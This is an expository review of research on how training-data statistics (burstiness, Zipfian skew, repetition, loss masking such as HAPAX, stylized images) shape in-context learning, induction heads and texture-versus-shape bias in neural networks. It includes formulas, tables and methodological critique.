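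## Varying data statistics to produce in-context learning and induction heads

The grammar experiments removed or replaced particular sentences and measured the networks' behaviour. Other researchers have changed broader statistics of the training data, such as how often an item recurs within one input, and then looked inside the networks for a known circuit. Most of this work is about in-context learning, the ability to learn from the input itself.

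**In-context learning** means using examples in the current input to solve a task, with no change to the network's weights. Given "Odile Varga opened the shop at nine. At noon, Odile", a language model can predict "Varga" even if the name never occurred in its training text. **In-weights learning** means solving a task with information that training stored in the weights, as when a network completes "Marie" with "Curie" although nothing earlier in the input mentions her.

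### The two-step circuit and its score

A transformer is a stack of layers, most of which contain several attention heads. At each token, a head spreads its attention over that token and the earlier ones, in proportions that add up to 1, and copies information from them in those proportions. Copying "Varga" takes two layers, because "Varga" and the second "Odile" have no information in common at the start. If each name is a single token, the steps are:

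1. In the first layer, a head at "Varga" attends to the token just before it and stores at Varga's position the information that the previous token was "Odile".
2. In a later layer, a head at the second "Odile" looks for a position that holds this information. It finds "Varga" and makes "Varga" more probable as the next token.

The second head is the **induction head**. Because the circuit matches and copies whatever tokens the input contains, it also works for pairs that never occurred in training.

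To find induction heads, researchers give a network a random sequence of n tokens followed by an exact copy of it. Memorized word pairs are no help on random tokens. The **prefix-matching score** of a head is its average attention from each token in the copy to the token that followed the same token the first time:

score = (1/n) × Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n

Here a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. With n = 3, the input might be "cup red six cup red six". The second "cup" is at position 4, and a perfect induction head attends only from there to "red" at position 2. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, take the score from Olsson and colleagues and use n = 50 where the input is long enough. They calculate that with room for only four tokens, where a head can score well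 by chance, it must score above 0.72 to beat random attention at the 1% significance level.

### Image sequences that allow either strategy

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues designed a task that a network can solve from the context or from its weights. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence has eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image, the query. The network has to predict the query's label. In the standard version, each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can memorize it.

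In a **bursty** sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight context images, so the network can find a matching image and copy its label. A second character also appears three times, which prevents the network from succeeding by choosing the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, all the characters are chosen at random from the whole set, so the context almost never includes the query's character and the network has to recall the label from its weights.

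After training, Chan and colleagues measured the two strategies separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the network four images of each of two characters absent from training, and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random for every sequence. Guessing between the two labels gives 50% accuracy. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the context. Guessing on this test is right about once in 1,600 attempts.

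The larger the share of bursty sequences in training, the better the networks did on the first test and the worse they did on the second. However, this manipulation changes two things at once, because each added bursty sequence gives the network an opportunity to copy and also replaces a sequence it could have solved only from memory.

Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened memorization, as more burstiness did. With more classes, each one appears less often, which alone could explain the weaker memorization. Chan and colleagues therefore compared networks after equal numbers of exposures per class, and the network with 1,600 classes still memorized much more slowly. They also created 12,800 classes by rotating and flipping the characters, which improved in-context learning further. Some of that gain may come from symmetrical characters,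 which look the same after a flip and so have several labels.

Giving each class several possible labels also promotes in-context learning. Chan and colleagues used one of a class's labels consistently within each sequence, so the model had to find the correct label from the context rather than from memory. More surprisingly, in-context learning also tended to improve when the images within a class varied more. This variation makes it harder to match images to examples in the context, but apparently it hinders memorization even more.

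In these experiments, no network kept both abilities at a high level, as large language models do. Chan and colleagues managed to combine them by making some classes much more common than others. They used a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of the class with rank x is

p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α

The exponent α sets the skew. The ten most common of the 12,800 classes supply 0.08% of the examples at α = 0, about 29% at α = 1 and about 94% at α = 2. At α = 1, roughly the skew of word frequencies in natural languages, the networks memorized the ten most common classes and used the context for new ones. With more skew, they lost in-context learning, presumably because rare classes contributed too little to the training error. They did not memorize the rare classes at any exponent.

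The balance at α = 1 is a little less impressive than it sounds because the in-context test compares only the probabilities of the labels 0 and 1. When Chan and colleagues allowed any label as an answer, these networks often chose one that was not in the context, though they still did significantly better than chance.

Architecture also mattered. Chan and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks and LSTMs of 2 and 12 layers on the same sequences, with 15 combinations of training settings for each. None ever rose above chance on the in-context test. They were no better than transformers at memorizing, so a stronger tendency to memorize can't explain the failure.

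Recurrent networks can also learn in context on some tasks. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, tested 13 architectures, including both of these, on simpler tasks in which every input had a new rule, and all 13 learned to use the context. The recurrent networks did well only with a few combinations of settings. The tasks also left no room for memorization, unlike Chan and colleagues' task.

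### Why the circuit appears suddenly

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a much smaller network, with two attention layers of one head each followed by a small classifier. The inputs were random points scattered around class centres instead of images. Burstiness, the number of classes, variation within classes and Zipfian skew had the same effects as in Chan and colleagues' experiments, so the effects don't depend on handwriting or on a 12-layer network.

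In Reddy's experiments, in-context learning arrived in two stages. Each input had eight item–label pairs, with labels drawn from a set of 32. First, the network slowly learned to choose at random among the labels in the context, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Then attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label appeared together, and accuracy jumped. When Reddy replaced the two attention layers with a formula with only two adjustable numbers, one for each step of the induction circuit, in-context learning still depended on the data in the same way. This is strong evidence that the circuit produces the effect.

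A simplified version of the formula shows why the onset is so abrupt. Let n be the number of pairs in the context, β the strength with which a label attends to the item before it, and α the strength with which the query attends to a label that carries matching information. (This α has nothing to do with the Zipf exponent.) Then

attention to the correct label = e^y / (e^y + 2n), where y = α × e^β / (e^β + n)

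With n = 8 and both strengths at zero, the correct label gets about 6% of the attention. Raising only β to 5 doesn't change this, and raising only α to 5 increases it to 10%, but raising both to 5 increases it to 88%. Each step has little effect without the other, so training strengthens them only slowly until both have begun to grow.

A third number, the strength of the connection between attended labels and the classifier's output, has to grow first. At the start it is the only one of the three with a non-zero slope, and the size of that slope is

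(m − n) / (m × (2n + 1))

where m is the total number of labels. For m = 32 and n = 8, this is about 0.04. If every label appears in every context, m equals n and the slope is zero. Reddy tested this case in the simplified network, and only two of six seeds learned the circuit. The full network also learned it reliably only when there were more labels than the context could hold.

Guessing among the labels in the context has little to do with copying the right one, but it gets the classifier working, which helps the circuit to form. So if altering the data prevents a circuit from forming, researchers may have removed an easier regularity that the network needed to learn first, rather than evidence for the circuit itself. The fixed sequence may be fairly general. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove that the three corresponding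 numbers always emerge in the same order in another simplified transformer.

### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million. In-context learning peaked and then faded while the training error kept falling, even though every training sequence was bursty and copying from the context would always have been enough. A researcher who compared datasets only at 500,000 steps would have mistaken a difference in timing for a lasting difference in strategy.

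Singh and colleagues suggested that the two strategies compete for space in the activity that layers pass to one another. In-context learning lasted longer in wider networks, which have more of this space. Width didn't consistently help networks that could solve their task only from the context, so its benefit probably came from reducing competition. A penalty on large weights stopped in-context learning from fading, at least for as long as the researchers trained the networks. The penalty still helped when they applied it only to the image encoder or to the layers where earlier work had located memorized information, but not when applied only to the attention layers.

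In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined the circuits in a two-layer network and found that its final strategy wasn't purely in-weights. Suppose character X had the label 24 in training and character Y had 25, and a test input swaps them. A network that learns from the context would answer 25 when asked about X. The fully trained network answered 24, but only because 24 was somewhere in the context. It had memorized which label to look for, and it copied that label regardless of the image next to it.

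The second-layer heads, which form half of the induction circuit, hardly changed during this switch, even though the network stopped learning from its context. The first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. Singh and colleagues confirmed that the second layer had stayed stable by putting its final weights into copies of the network saved earlier in training, which left the behaviour almost the same at every stage after the initial jump.

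The shared heads may also explain why in-context learning appeared at all. When Singh and colleagues randomized the labels for each sequence, so that only in-context learning could succeed, networks learned it very slowly. They learned it quickly if they started with a frozen second layer from an ordinary run. Fixed labels make memorization possible, but they also helped form the heads that both strategies use, so removing the data that supports one strategy can delay the other.

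In the 2023 paper, Singh and colleagues proposed that the memorized strategy eventually wins because an attention head always gives a little attention to the wrong items. It can therefore never match perfectly, and the network can still reduce its error by relying on memory. In the 2025 paper, Singh and colleagues suggested another difficulty, which is that the matching image in the context is usually a different drawing of the query's character and varies from one sequence to the next, while the memorized label stays the same. They tested this by putting an exact copy of the query image in the context. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a larger one.

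The number of patterns to memorize also affects whether the induction circuit forms and lasts. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained networks on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence followed one of K tables that gave the probability of each symbol given the one before it. With few tables, the network memorized them and never formed the induction circuit. Above a first threshold, the circuit appeared, but memorization later replaced it. Gibson and colleagues infer that above a second threshold, K₂, the circuit lasts indefinitely, because the network can't store so many tables. They base this on networks trained with fewer than K₂ tables, where the circuit's lifetime grew roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂ − K)².

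This fits the earlier finding that in-context learning fades more slowly when there are more classes. It may also help explain why Reddy's small network showed no fading, since that network may have had less capacity to memorize its data.

There is some evidence that in-context learning fades in language models. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2025) put random, meaningless tokens into sentences like "The dog is happy" and used a probe to test whether models' internal activity distinguished the noun from the adjective. In MultiBERTs, a set of public models with checkpoints saved during training, the probe's accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. The effect of context on ordinary words declined far more slowly. The models therefore lost a narrow ability, which was to handle tokens that their weights hold no information about, and a probe can't establish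 whether they ever used it.

### When induction heads form in language models

Language models have no image labels to memorize, and real text isn't divided into bursty and non-bursty sequences. Aoyama and colleagues therefore studied ordinary next-word prediction. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of English web text, and added six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they took the highest prefix-matching score among its heads and located the point where it began its steep rise. Two settings largely predicted that point:

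U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of weight updates before the rise, B is the number of sequences in a batch, and C is the context size, the number of tokens in a sequence. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the calculation is

U ≈ 574,000 / (2.79 × 73.5) ≈ 2,800 updates

Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so this is about 46 million tokens. In three runs with these settings, the rise began after about 3,200 updates on average. Doubling the batch size lowers the predicted number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. A reference run and an altered run therefore need the same batch and context sizes. Otherwise, the circuit may appear earlier in one of them for reasons unrelated to the data's content.

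Model size had no detectable effect. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986, but this figure overstates the law's accuracy because both numbers contain the batch and context sizes as factors. When Aoyama and colleagues predicted U for models they had left out of the fit, the law still predicted well, explaining 77% to 93% of the variation.

According to the law, longer contexts make the circuit form earlier. Muşat and colleagues derive the opposite for their simplified task, where the time to emergence grows with the square of the context length. This is probably because a longer context in ordinary text adds tokens to every update and contains more repeated pairs, while in a pure copying task it mainly adds wrong items to search through. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that this search problem eventually outweighs the benefits of longer contexts in language models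 too, since some of their models with very long contexts formed the circuit later.

### How much repetition is enough

To isolate the effect of repetition, Aoyama and colleagues selected passages of real text so that a chosen share contained a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens, while keeping batch and context size the same. A larger share produced stronger induction heads but did not significantly change when they appeared. With repeated pairs in only 30% of passages, no induction heads formed. Passages without repeats may also differ in topic or style, so this method isolates repetition less well than removing the training signal for copying from otherwise unchanged text.

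They then generated text with precise amounts of repetition, using two measures:

- **Repetition frequency** is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same passage.
- **Reliability** is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

In "red cup and red cup by red door", three of the eight tokens are repeats (the second "red", the second "cup" and the third "red"), so the frequency is 3/8. Of these, only the second "red" is followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 1/3.

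The generated text followed the word-pair statistics of real English, with passages of 64 tokens, and the chosen frequency and reliability applied to the second half of each passage. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. A fairly sharp boundary separated the combinations that produced induction heads from those that didn't, and they summarized it as

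reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.1, this gives 0.156 × 2.39, or about 0.37. In the grid, models at that frequency formed induction heads at reliabilities of 0.3 and above, but not at 0.1 or 0.2. The formula is therefore slightly too strict as a yes-or-no rule, because it marks the point where the fitted prefix-matching score reaches one half. At a reliability of 0.3, the same fit gives a score of about 0.24, which is a weak induction head.

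Reliability matters more than frequency for forming induction heads. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9% of tokens begin a repeated pair, and induction heads form. With a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, the percentage is the same, but no induction heads form. At that reliability, a repeated token usually has a new successor, so a network that copied the old one would mostly be wrong.

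The boundary doesn't hold for real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, passages of 64 tokens have an average reliability of only about 0.07. No model in the grid formed induction heads even at 0.1, yet models trained on real passages of this length did. One likely reason is that the generated text applied the same reliability to every token, while real text with a low average can still include many highly reliable pairs. For example, a rare first name may nearly always be followed by the same surname, while "the" is followed by a different token almost every time.

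### Nine artificial languages

The grid used the word-pair statistics of English throughout, so it couldn't show whether those statistics matter. Aoyama and colleagues therefore built nine artificial languages with 10,000 tokens each. Token frequencies followed a uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian distribution, with three languages for each. One of the three had both **local dependency**, meaning that each token affects which token comes next, and categories of tokens with similar successors, much like parts of speech. Another had only local dependency, and the third had neither.

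They trained models on each language at three levels of repetition. With frequency and reliability both at 0.1, no model formed induction heads. With both at 0.9, models formed them on all six languages with local dependency, regardless of the language's shape or whether it had categories. Near the boundary, at frequency 0.1 and reliability 0.3, only models trained on the Zipfian language with local dependency and categories formed them.

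Models trained on the three languages without local dependency never developed induction heads, as measured by the prefix-matching score. But on other measures, including whether the model predicted the correct repeated token, some of them copied at the highest level of repetition, possibly through a different mechanism, so it would be too strong to call local dependency necessary. These languages were also much harder to predict, with 9.5 to 13.3 bits of uncertainty per token against 6.2 to 6.5 for the others, which could account for part of the difference.

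### Why Zipfian data matters more in some tasks

The studies seem to disagree about how important a Zipfian distribution is.

| Study | Task | Effect of Zipfian skew |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Label images, with fixed labels in training | An exponent of 1 allows both kinds of learning, and more skew ends in-context learning |
| Reddy | The same with random points | An exponent of 1 allows both kinds of learning |
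| Singh and colleagues (2023) | Label images, with much longer training | An exponent of 1 delays the peak and slows the fading, and an exponent of 2 prevents in-context learning |
| Anand and colleagues | Fill in masked tokens in an artificial language | An exponent of 1.5 or more eventually ends in-context learning |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Predict the next token in nine artificial languages | The distribution matters only near the boundary |

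In the first four tasks, a network can succeed on common items by memorizing them, and the skew determines how well memorization works overall. Moderate skew leaves enough rare items that the network benefits from using the context. When the skew is extreme, a few common items account for nearly all the training error, so memorizing them is enough.

Aoyama and colleagues' artificial languages allow much less of this competition, because memorization cannot predict which pairs a particular passage will repeat. They also held the frequency and reliability of repetition fixed while they changed the distribution. In natural text, skew creates repetition because common words recur often. Their design removes that effect, so Zipfian word frequencies could still play a large role in real text. To measure that role, researchers could vary the skew twice, once letting repetition change with it and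 once holding repetition constant.

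## Removing repeated patterns from the training signal

Language models become much better at using context at about the time their induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggested that these heads, which find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed it, underlie in-context learning in general. But many tasks need more than copying. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to answer "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. Do models trained on ordinary text need induction heads, or the repetitive data that produces them, to learn tasks like this?

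Disabling induction heads in a finished model can't show whether the model needed them earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that some heads start as induction heads and later take on other roles in in-context learning, so a model might need induction heads early on and hardly use them by the end. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this by retraining models in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025), which they revised and retitled *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2026). Their models learned to do in-context learning tasks with very little copying. An earlier study seems to contradict this result, because removing repeated patterns from the training text cut in-context learning by half.

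### Phrases that share a template

In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for **parallel structures**, pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template. Exact repeats are the simplest case. An article on infant deaths might also contain "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "infant mortality in 2013", which resemble two examples of one small task, predicting a year after "in".

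Chen and colleagues had no list of templates to search for. They reasoned that if two phrases follow the same pattern, training a model on one should improve its predictions of the other. They took the smallest GPT-2 model, with weights w, and made one training step on the last token x₁ of the earlier phrase, given its context c₁:

w′ = w + η × ∇ log p(x₁ | c₁; w)

They then measured how much this step helped with the last token x₂ of the later phrase:

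strength = log p(x₂ | c₂; w′) − log p(x₂ | c₂; w)

The context c₁ is all the preceding text, but c₂ is only the last dozen tokens or fewer. Because c₂ usually leaves out the earlier phrase, any improvement has to come from the changed weights. To save computation, Chen and colleagues took each step on 128 earlier tokens at once, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.71 with scores from separate steps. The phrases they detected were 343 tokens apart on average.

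The researchers replaced the last token of the later phrase in each of the highest-scoring pairs with a random one. They continued training four released GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on text like that used to train GPT-2, because training from scratch would have cost too much. These models had already learned from parallel structures, so the experiment shows what makes a model lose an ability, which may differ from what it needs to acquire it. Besides removing evidence, the random tokens teach the model that patterns in the context are unreliable.

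The test used nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a list, with 64 to 128 examples in each prompt. Removing the repeated patterns lowered accuracy above chance by 51% on average, compared with about 2% when Chen and colleagues replaced the same number of random tokens. The relative loss was about 71% in the smallest model and 38% in the largest, although the largest lost slightly more in percentage points. The models could still learn the tasks through fine-tuning, and after 128 examples, those trained on the two kinds of noisy text differed by at most half a point.

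Exact repetition can't explain the whole effect. When Chen and colleagues left pairs of phrases that ended in the same two tokens intact, accuracy still fell by 38% and performance on the copying task by 82%. Some of this decline may have come from losing single repeated tokens, since a repeated "2013" could still count as a parallel structure if the word before it was different.

### Masking what a model could copy

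Şahin and colleagues trained their models from scratch and left the text unchanged, using loss masking to remove the reward for copying. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It excludes a token from the prediction error if that token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context window. If each word below is one token, the method masks the words in bold:

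Odile Varga opened the shop at nine, and at noon Odile **Varga** closed the **shop**.

The second "Odile" still counts, because "noon Odile" is a new pair. So does "closed", since copying would have produced "opened". The training loss is

L = −(1/|U|) × Σ log p(x_t | all earlier tokens), summed over the positions t in U

where U is the set of unmasked positions and |U| is their number.

Şahin and colleagues trained a reference model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion weights, on about 40 billion tokens of varied text. HAPAX training masked 31.7% of the tokens. To test copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the reference model's.

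They then compared two kinds of task, with five examples in each prompt. In an **extractive** task, such as picking the first of three listed words, the answer is in the input. An **abstractive** task, such as naming a country's capital, requires an answer that isn't in the input. The difference between the HAPAX model and the reference model was statistically significant on 24 extractive tasks, and the HAPAX model did worse on 23 of them. On picking the first of three words, its accuracy was 19%, compared with 95% for the reference model and 33% for choosing at random.

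On abstractive tasks, the 2025 version reports that HAPAX did better on 13 of the 21 tasks with a significant difference. When the examples never contained the correct answer to the test question, it did better on 24 of 25. The revised counts are 13 of 22 and 26 of 28. The average scores put these counts in perspective:

| | Reference | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens masked | None | 31.7% | 52.5% |
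| All 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| The same, with correct answers kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| Four tasks on word forms and meanings | 30.3% | 39.8% | 18.3% |
| Translating single words into English (eight languages) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| Three tasks on whole sentences or passages | 39.2% | 9.4% | 0.4% |

The stricter version also masks near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space before it. It reduced copying of random tokens by 89%. The resulting model did worse than the reference model on most abstractive tasks, but it named 29% of capitals correctly, about the same share as the reference model. This version masks more than half of all tokens, so the worse results may come partly from having less to train on. Şahin and colleagues ran no control that masked that many tokens at random.

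### A model that avoids repetition

HAPAX not only removes practice at copying but also discourages copying. It trains the model only on tokens that don't complete a repeat of an earlier pair, so the model can lower its error by assigning such repeats a lower probability. The HAPAX model apparently learned to do this, since its accuracy at continuing repeated passages from Wikipedia rose at first and then declined as training went on.

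This makes the result of 26 out of 28 less impressive. When the examples never contain the correct answer, copying from them is always wrong, so a model that avoids repetition has an advantage. In the sentiment task, for instance, the answer is "positive" or "negative", so excluding the correct answer leaves five examples that all have the other one. The reference model's accuracy fell from 65% to 3%, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17% to 37%. The standard test has the opposite bias, since a copied label is often right.

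The fairest comparison comes from tasks whose answers rarely recur, where excluding the correct answer makes little difference. HAPAX formed 77% of plurals correctly, against 64% for the reference model, and 78% of past tenses, against 55%. It also did about as well or better on all eight translation tasks, though both models were poor at them. So the finding that abstractive learning survives HAPAX doesn't depend on a test biased against copying. Going from one example to five also improved accuracy on most tasks, so the models don't simply know the answers without help from the prompt.

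### What formed inside the networks

In the reference model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and its score rose gradually over about 1,800 training steps. Of the HAPAX model's ten strongest prefix-matching heads, six made the matched token less probable, compared with two of ten in the reference model. We would expect this if the HAPAX model was learning to avoid repetition, since it has to find a repeat before it can avoid it.

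Şahin and colleagues suggest that the remaining prefix matching comes partly from the starting weights. They took activations carrying information about previous tokens from a partly trained reference model and inserted them into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads whose scores rose included two of the three strongest in the finished HAPAX model. The starting weights may influence which heads do the matching, but the increased score is still far below the surviving head's 0.8, so training must account for most of that head's strength.

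Other heads involved in in-context learning formed normally, including function-vector heads, whose output summarizes the task that the examples demonstrate. Disabling these heads harmed abstractive learning more than disabling the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did.

The timing of learning is also evidence against the idea that induction heads are a necessary early stage. A common measure of in-context learning is the error on the 50th token of a text minus the error on the 500th. In the reference model, this measure jumped when the induction heads formed, while in the HAPAX model it eventually became negative. But both models improved gradually, and by about the same amount, on tokens they could not have copied, so the jump mostly reflects copying. Accuracy on abstractive tasks also began to rise at about the same time in both models.

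Before settling on masking, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress the induction circuit directly. When they penalized the attention pattern of induction heads, models learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they repeatedly reset the weights of induction heads in a small model, it ended up with three times as many of these heads as usual. The models still learned to copy as long as the training data rewarded it.

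### How far the evidence goes

A control run masked 31.7% of positions at random. After 5,000 steps, its error on unseen text was 2.70, close to the reference model's 2.67, while the HAPAX model's was 3.76. So the number of masked tokens alone can't explain HAPAX's higher error. But the control stopped a quarter of the way through training, when abstractive learning had only recently begun, so it can't show how random masking affects final accuracy on those tasks. Random positions are also probably harder to predict than the ones HAPAX masks, which include the second word of common pairs such as "of the".

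The main comparison has only one training run per condition, so its error bars and significance tests cover variation between test questions but not between runs. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of models with new seeds, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. In these pairs, the reference models had 8 and 9 heads above 0.8, while the HAPAX models had 1 and 2, and abstractive learning again began at similar times. In a single pair of models with 2.8 billion weights each, HAPAX averaged 25.2% on the abstractive tasks, against 23.0% for the reference model.

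Every pair therefore supports the finding that abstractive learning can develop with few strong induction heads. The evidence that HAPAX improves abstractive learning is weaker, because the detailed scores come from one pair of runs at each size. The results also don't show that abstractive learning can develop without any induction heads. Every HAPAX model had at least one strong prefix-matching head, and masked words remained visible in the input, so the models could still learn to match patterns wherever this helped predict an unmasked word.

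A more complete test might choose tokens by their effect on the circuit. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) estimated how giving each token more weight in training would affect each attention head of a language model with three million parameters. When they gave less weight to the tokens that these estimates tied most closely to the induction circuit, the circuit formed later or not at all. If this also works in a model large enough to learn abstractive tasks, researchers could test whether those tasks need any induction heads.

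### Two studies of different signals

The apparent conflict between Chen and colleagues and Şahin and colleagues largely disappears when we compare what each removed:

| Later phrase in a passage | Parallel structures removed | Parallel structures removed, exact repeats spared | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Odile Varga", after an earlier "Odile Varga" | "Varga" can become a random token | Unchanged | "Varga" stays visible but doesn't count in training |
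| "infant mortality in 2013", after "mortality rates again in 2015" | "2013" can become a random token | "2013" can become a random token | Normal training on "2013" |

HAPAX stops training models to complete exact repeats, but still trains them to predict a new word in a familiar template. Models may learn abstractive tasks from these templates, since naming the capital of Egypt after two other capitals also means continuing a pattern with a new word. In-context learning got worse when Chen and colleagues removed both kinds of pattern, and it still got worse when they left the exact repeats in.

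*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that suppressing copying does not replace practice at a task. Its prompts define invented word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. After an example like "big one zud = zud-or-um", a model has to give the form for "big many wug". Copying the endings from the example gives "wug-or-um", while applying the definitions gives the correct form, "wug-or-nak". The researchers continued training a small model with a penalty that almost stopped ten copying heads from attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never produced the correct form. Models did learn to produce it after further training on documents containing definitions of such endings, followed by questions about them.

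Their results also suggest that some kinds of in-context learning develop too late in training for HAPAX to test. One model with seven billion weights rose above chance on this task only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, nearly 40 times as many as Şahin and colleagues used to train their main models.

The template explanation has not yet been tested in models trained from scratch, and the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and methods of removal. A direct test would train several models on the same text from the same starting weights. One would train with exact repeats masked, one with the other parallel structures masked, and one with both masked, and each would have a control with the same number of other tokens masked. If the template explanation is right, masking templates should harm abstractive learning much more than masking exact repeats does.

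## Replacing texture in training images to shift networks toward shape

HAPAX removes the reward for copying, an easy strategy, and leaves the model to learn others. Researchers have done something similar with photographs. An image network can often recognize a cat from a patch of fur, so ordinary training may do little to teach it the animal's outline. If the fur no longer helps identify the animal, the network has to use other features.

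Most of this work uses convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image and combine the results layer by layer. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) challenged many researchers' assumption that CNNs assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They also tried to shift the networks from texture toward shape by altering the training images.

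### Giving every photograph the wrong texture

They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the style of another. The fast version they chose works in four steps:

1. An image network turns a photograph and a painting into feature maps, each of which records how strongly one filter responds at every position.
2. For each map, the program computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the responses. These numbers capture much of a picture's style.
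3. It rescales the photograph's maps to match the painting's: new map = σ_painting × (photo map − μ_photo) / σ_photo + μ_painting.
4. Another network turns the new maps back into a picture.

Strong responses stay in the same places, so the outline of a cat mostly survives, but brushstrokes replace its fur. Geirhos and colleagues did this once for every ImageNet picture, each time using a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. In the resulting dataset, **Stylized-ImageNet**, texture is almost unrelated to the label.

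To find out which cue a network prefers, they built the **cue-conflict test**. Its images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The sources were 160 objects and 48 textures from 16 categories, and all four of the CNNs under test had classified every source correctly. The test images came from a different style-transfer program, so a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet couldn't do well merely by adapting to the quirks of the first one. **Shape bias** is

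shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, report the raw counts for a small CNN on 100 conflict images. After training on ordinary photographs, the network gave 11 shape answers and 39 texture answers, so its shape bias was 11 / (11 + 39) = 22%. The table also includes two networks trained first on altered pictures, then on a mixture of altered and ordinary ones. Edge maps are outline drawings that a program extracts from photographs.

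| First training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 50 | 22% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 64 | 94% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 39 | 75% |

The network trained on edge maps recognized more shapes than the one trained on stylized photographs, so Mummadi and colleagues call it the more shape-biased of the two. Its shape bias as calculated by the formula is lower, however, because it also recognized more textures.

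### From 22% to 81%

In the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, while four CNNs trained on ordinary ImageNet ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. One of the four, a standard 50-layer network called ResNet-50, went from 22.1% to 81% when it was trained on Stylized-ImageNet instead. The architecture was the same in both cases, so it doesn't force the network to prefer texture.

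Geirhos and colleagues also tested each network on the dataset it hadn't been trained on, and repeated the comparison with BagNets. These are versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small square patches of the image, up to 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. They combine evidence from all the patches but can't use how distant parts are arranged. The table shows how often the correct class was among a network's top five guesses, which would happen 0.5% of the time by chance.

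| Network | Photographs → photographs | Photographs → stylized | Stylized → stylized | Stylized → photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

ResNet-50 classified stylized pictures poorly after training on photographs, but training on stylized pictures enabled it to classify photographs well. Geirhos and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign that shape is the more general cue.

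The networks started their stylized training from weights already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results than training from scratch. The 82.6% may therefore partly reflect the earlier training on photographs. Sixty passes through the stylized pictures, with large weight updates at first, probably overwrote much of that training, but Geirhos and colleagues give no figures for networks trained from scratch. Strictly speaking, then, this isn't a controlled-rearing experiment. It shows that new data can change a network's preference, which is slightly weaker than showing what the network would have learned without ordinary photographs.

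The BagNets provide a check on whether the alteration worked, much like a check for leakage in filtered text. If small patches of the stylized pictures were still enough to identify the class, BagNets would have classified those pictures well. The 9-pixel version's accuracy fell from 70% to 10%, so style transfer removed most of the class information in such patches, and ResNet-50 must have used larger regions to reach 79%.

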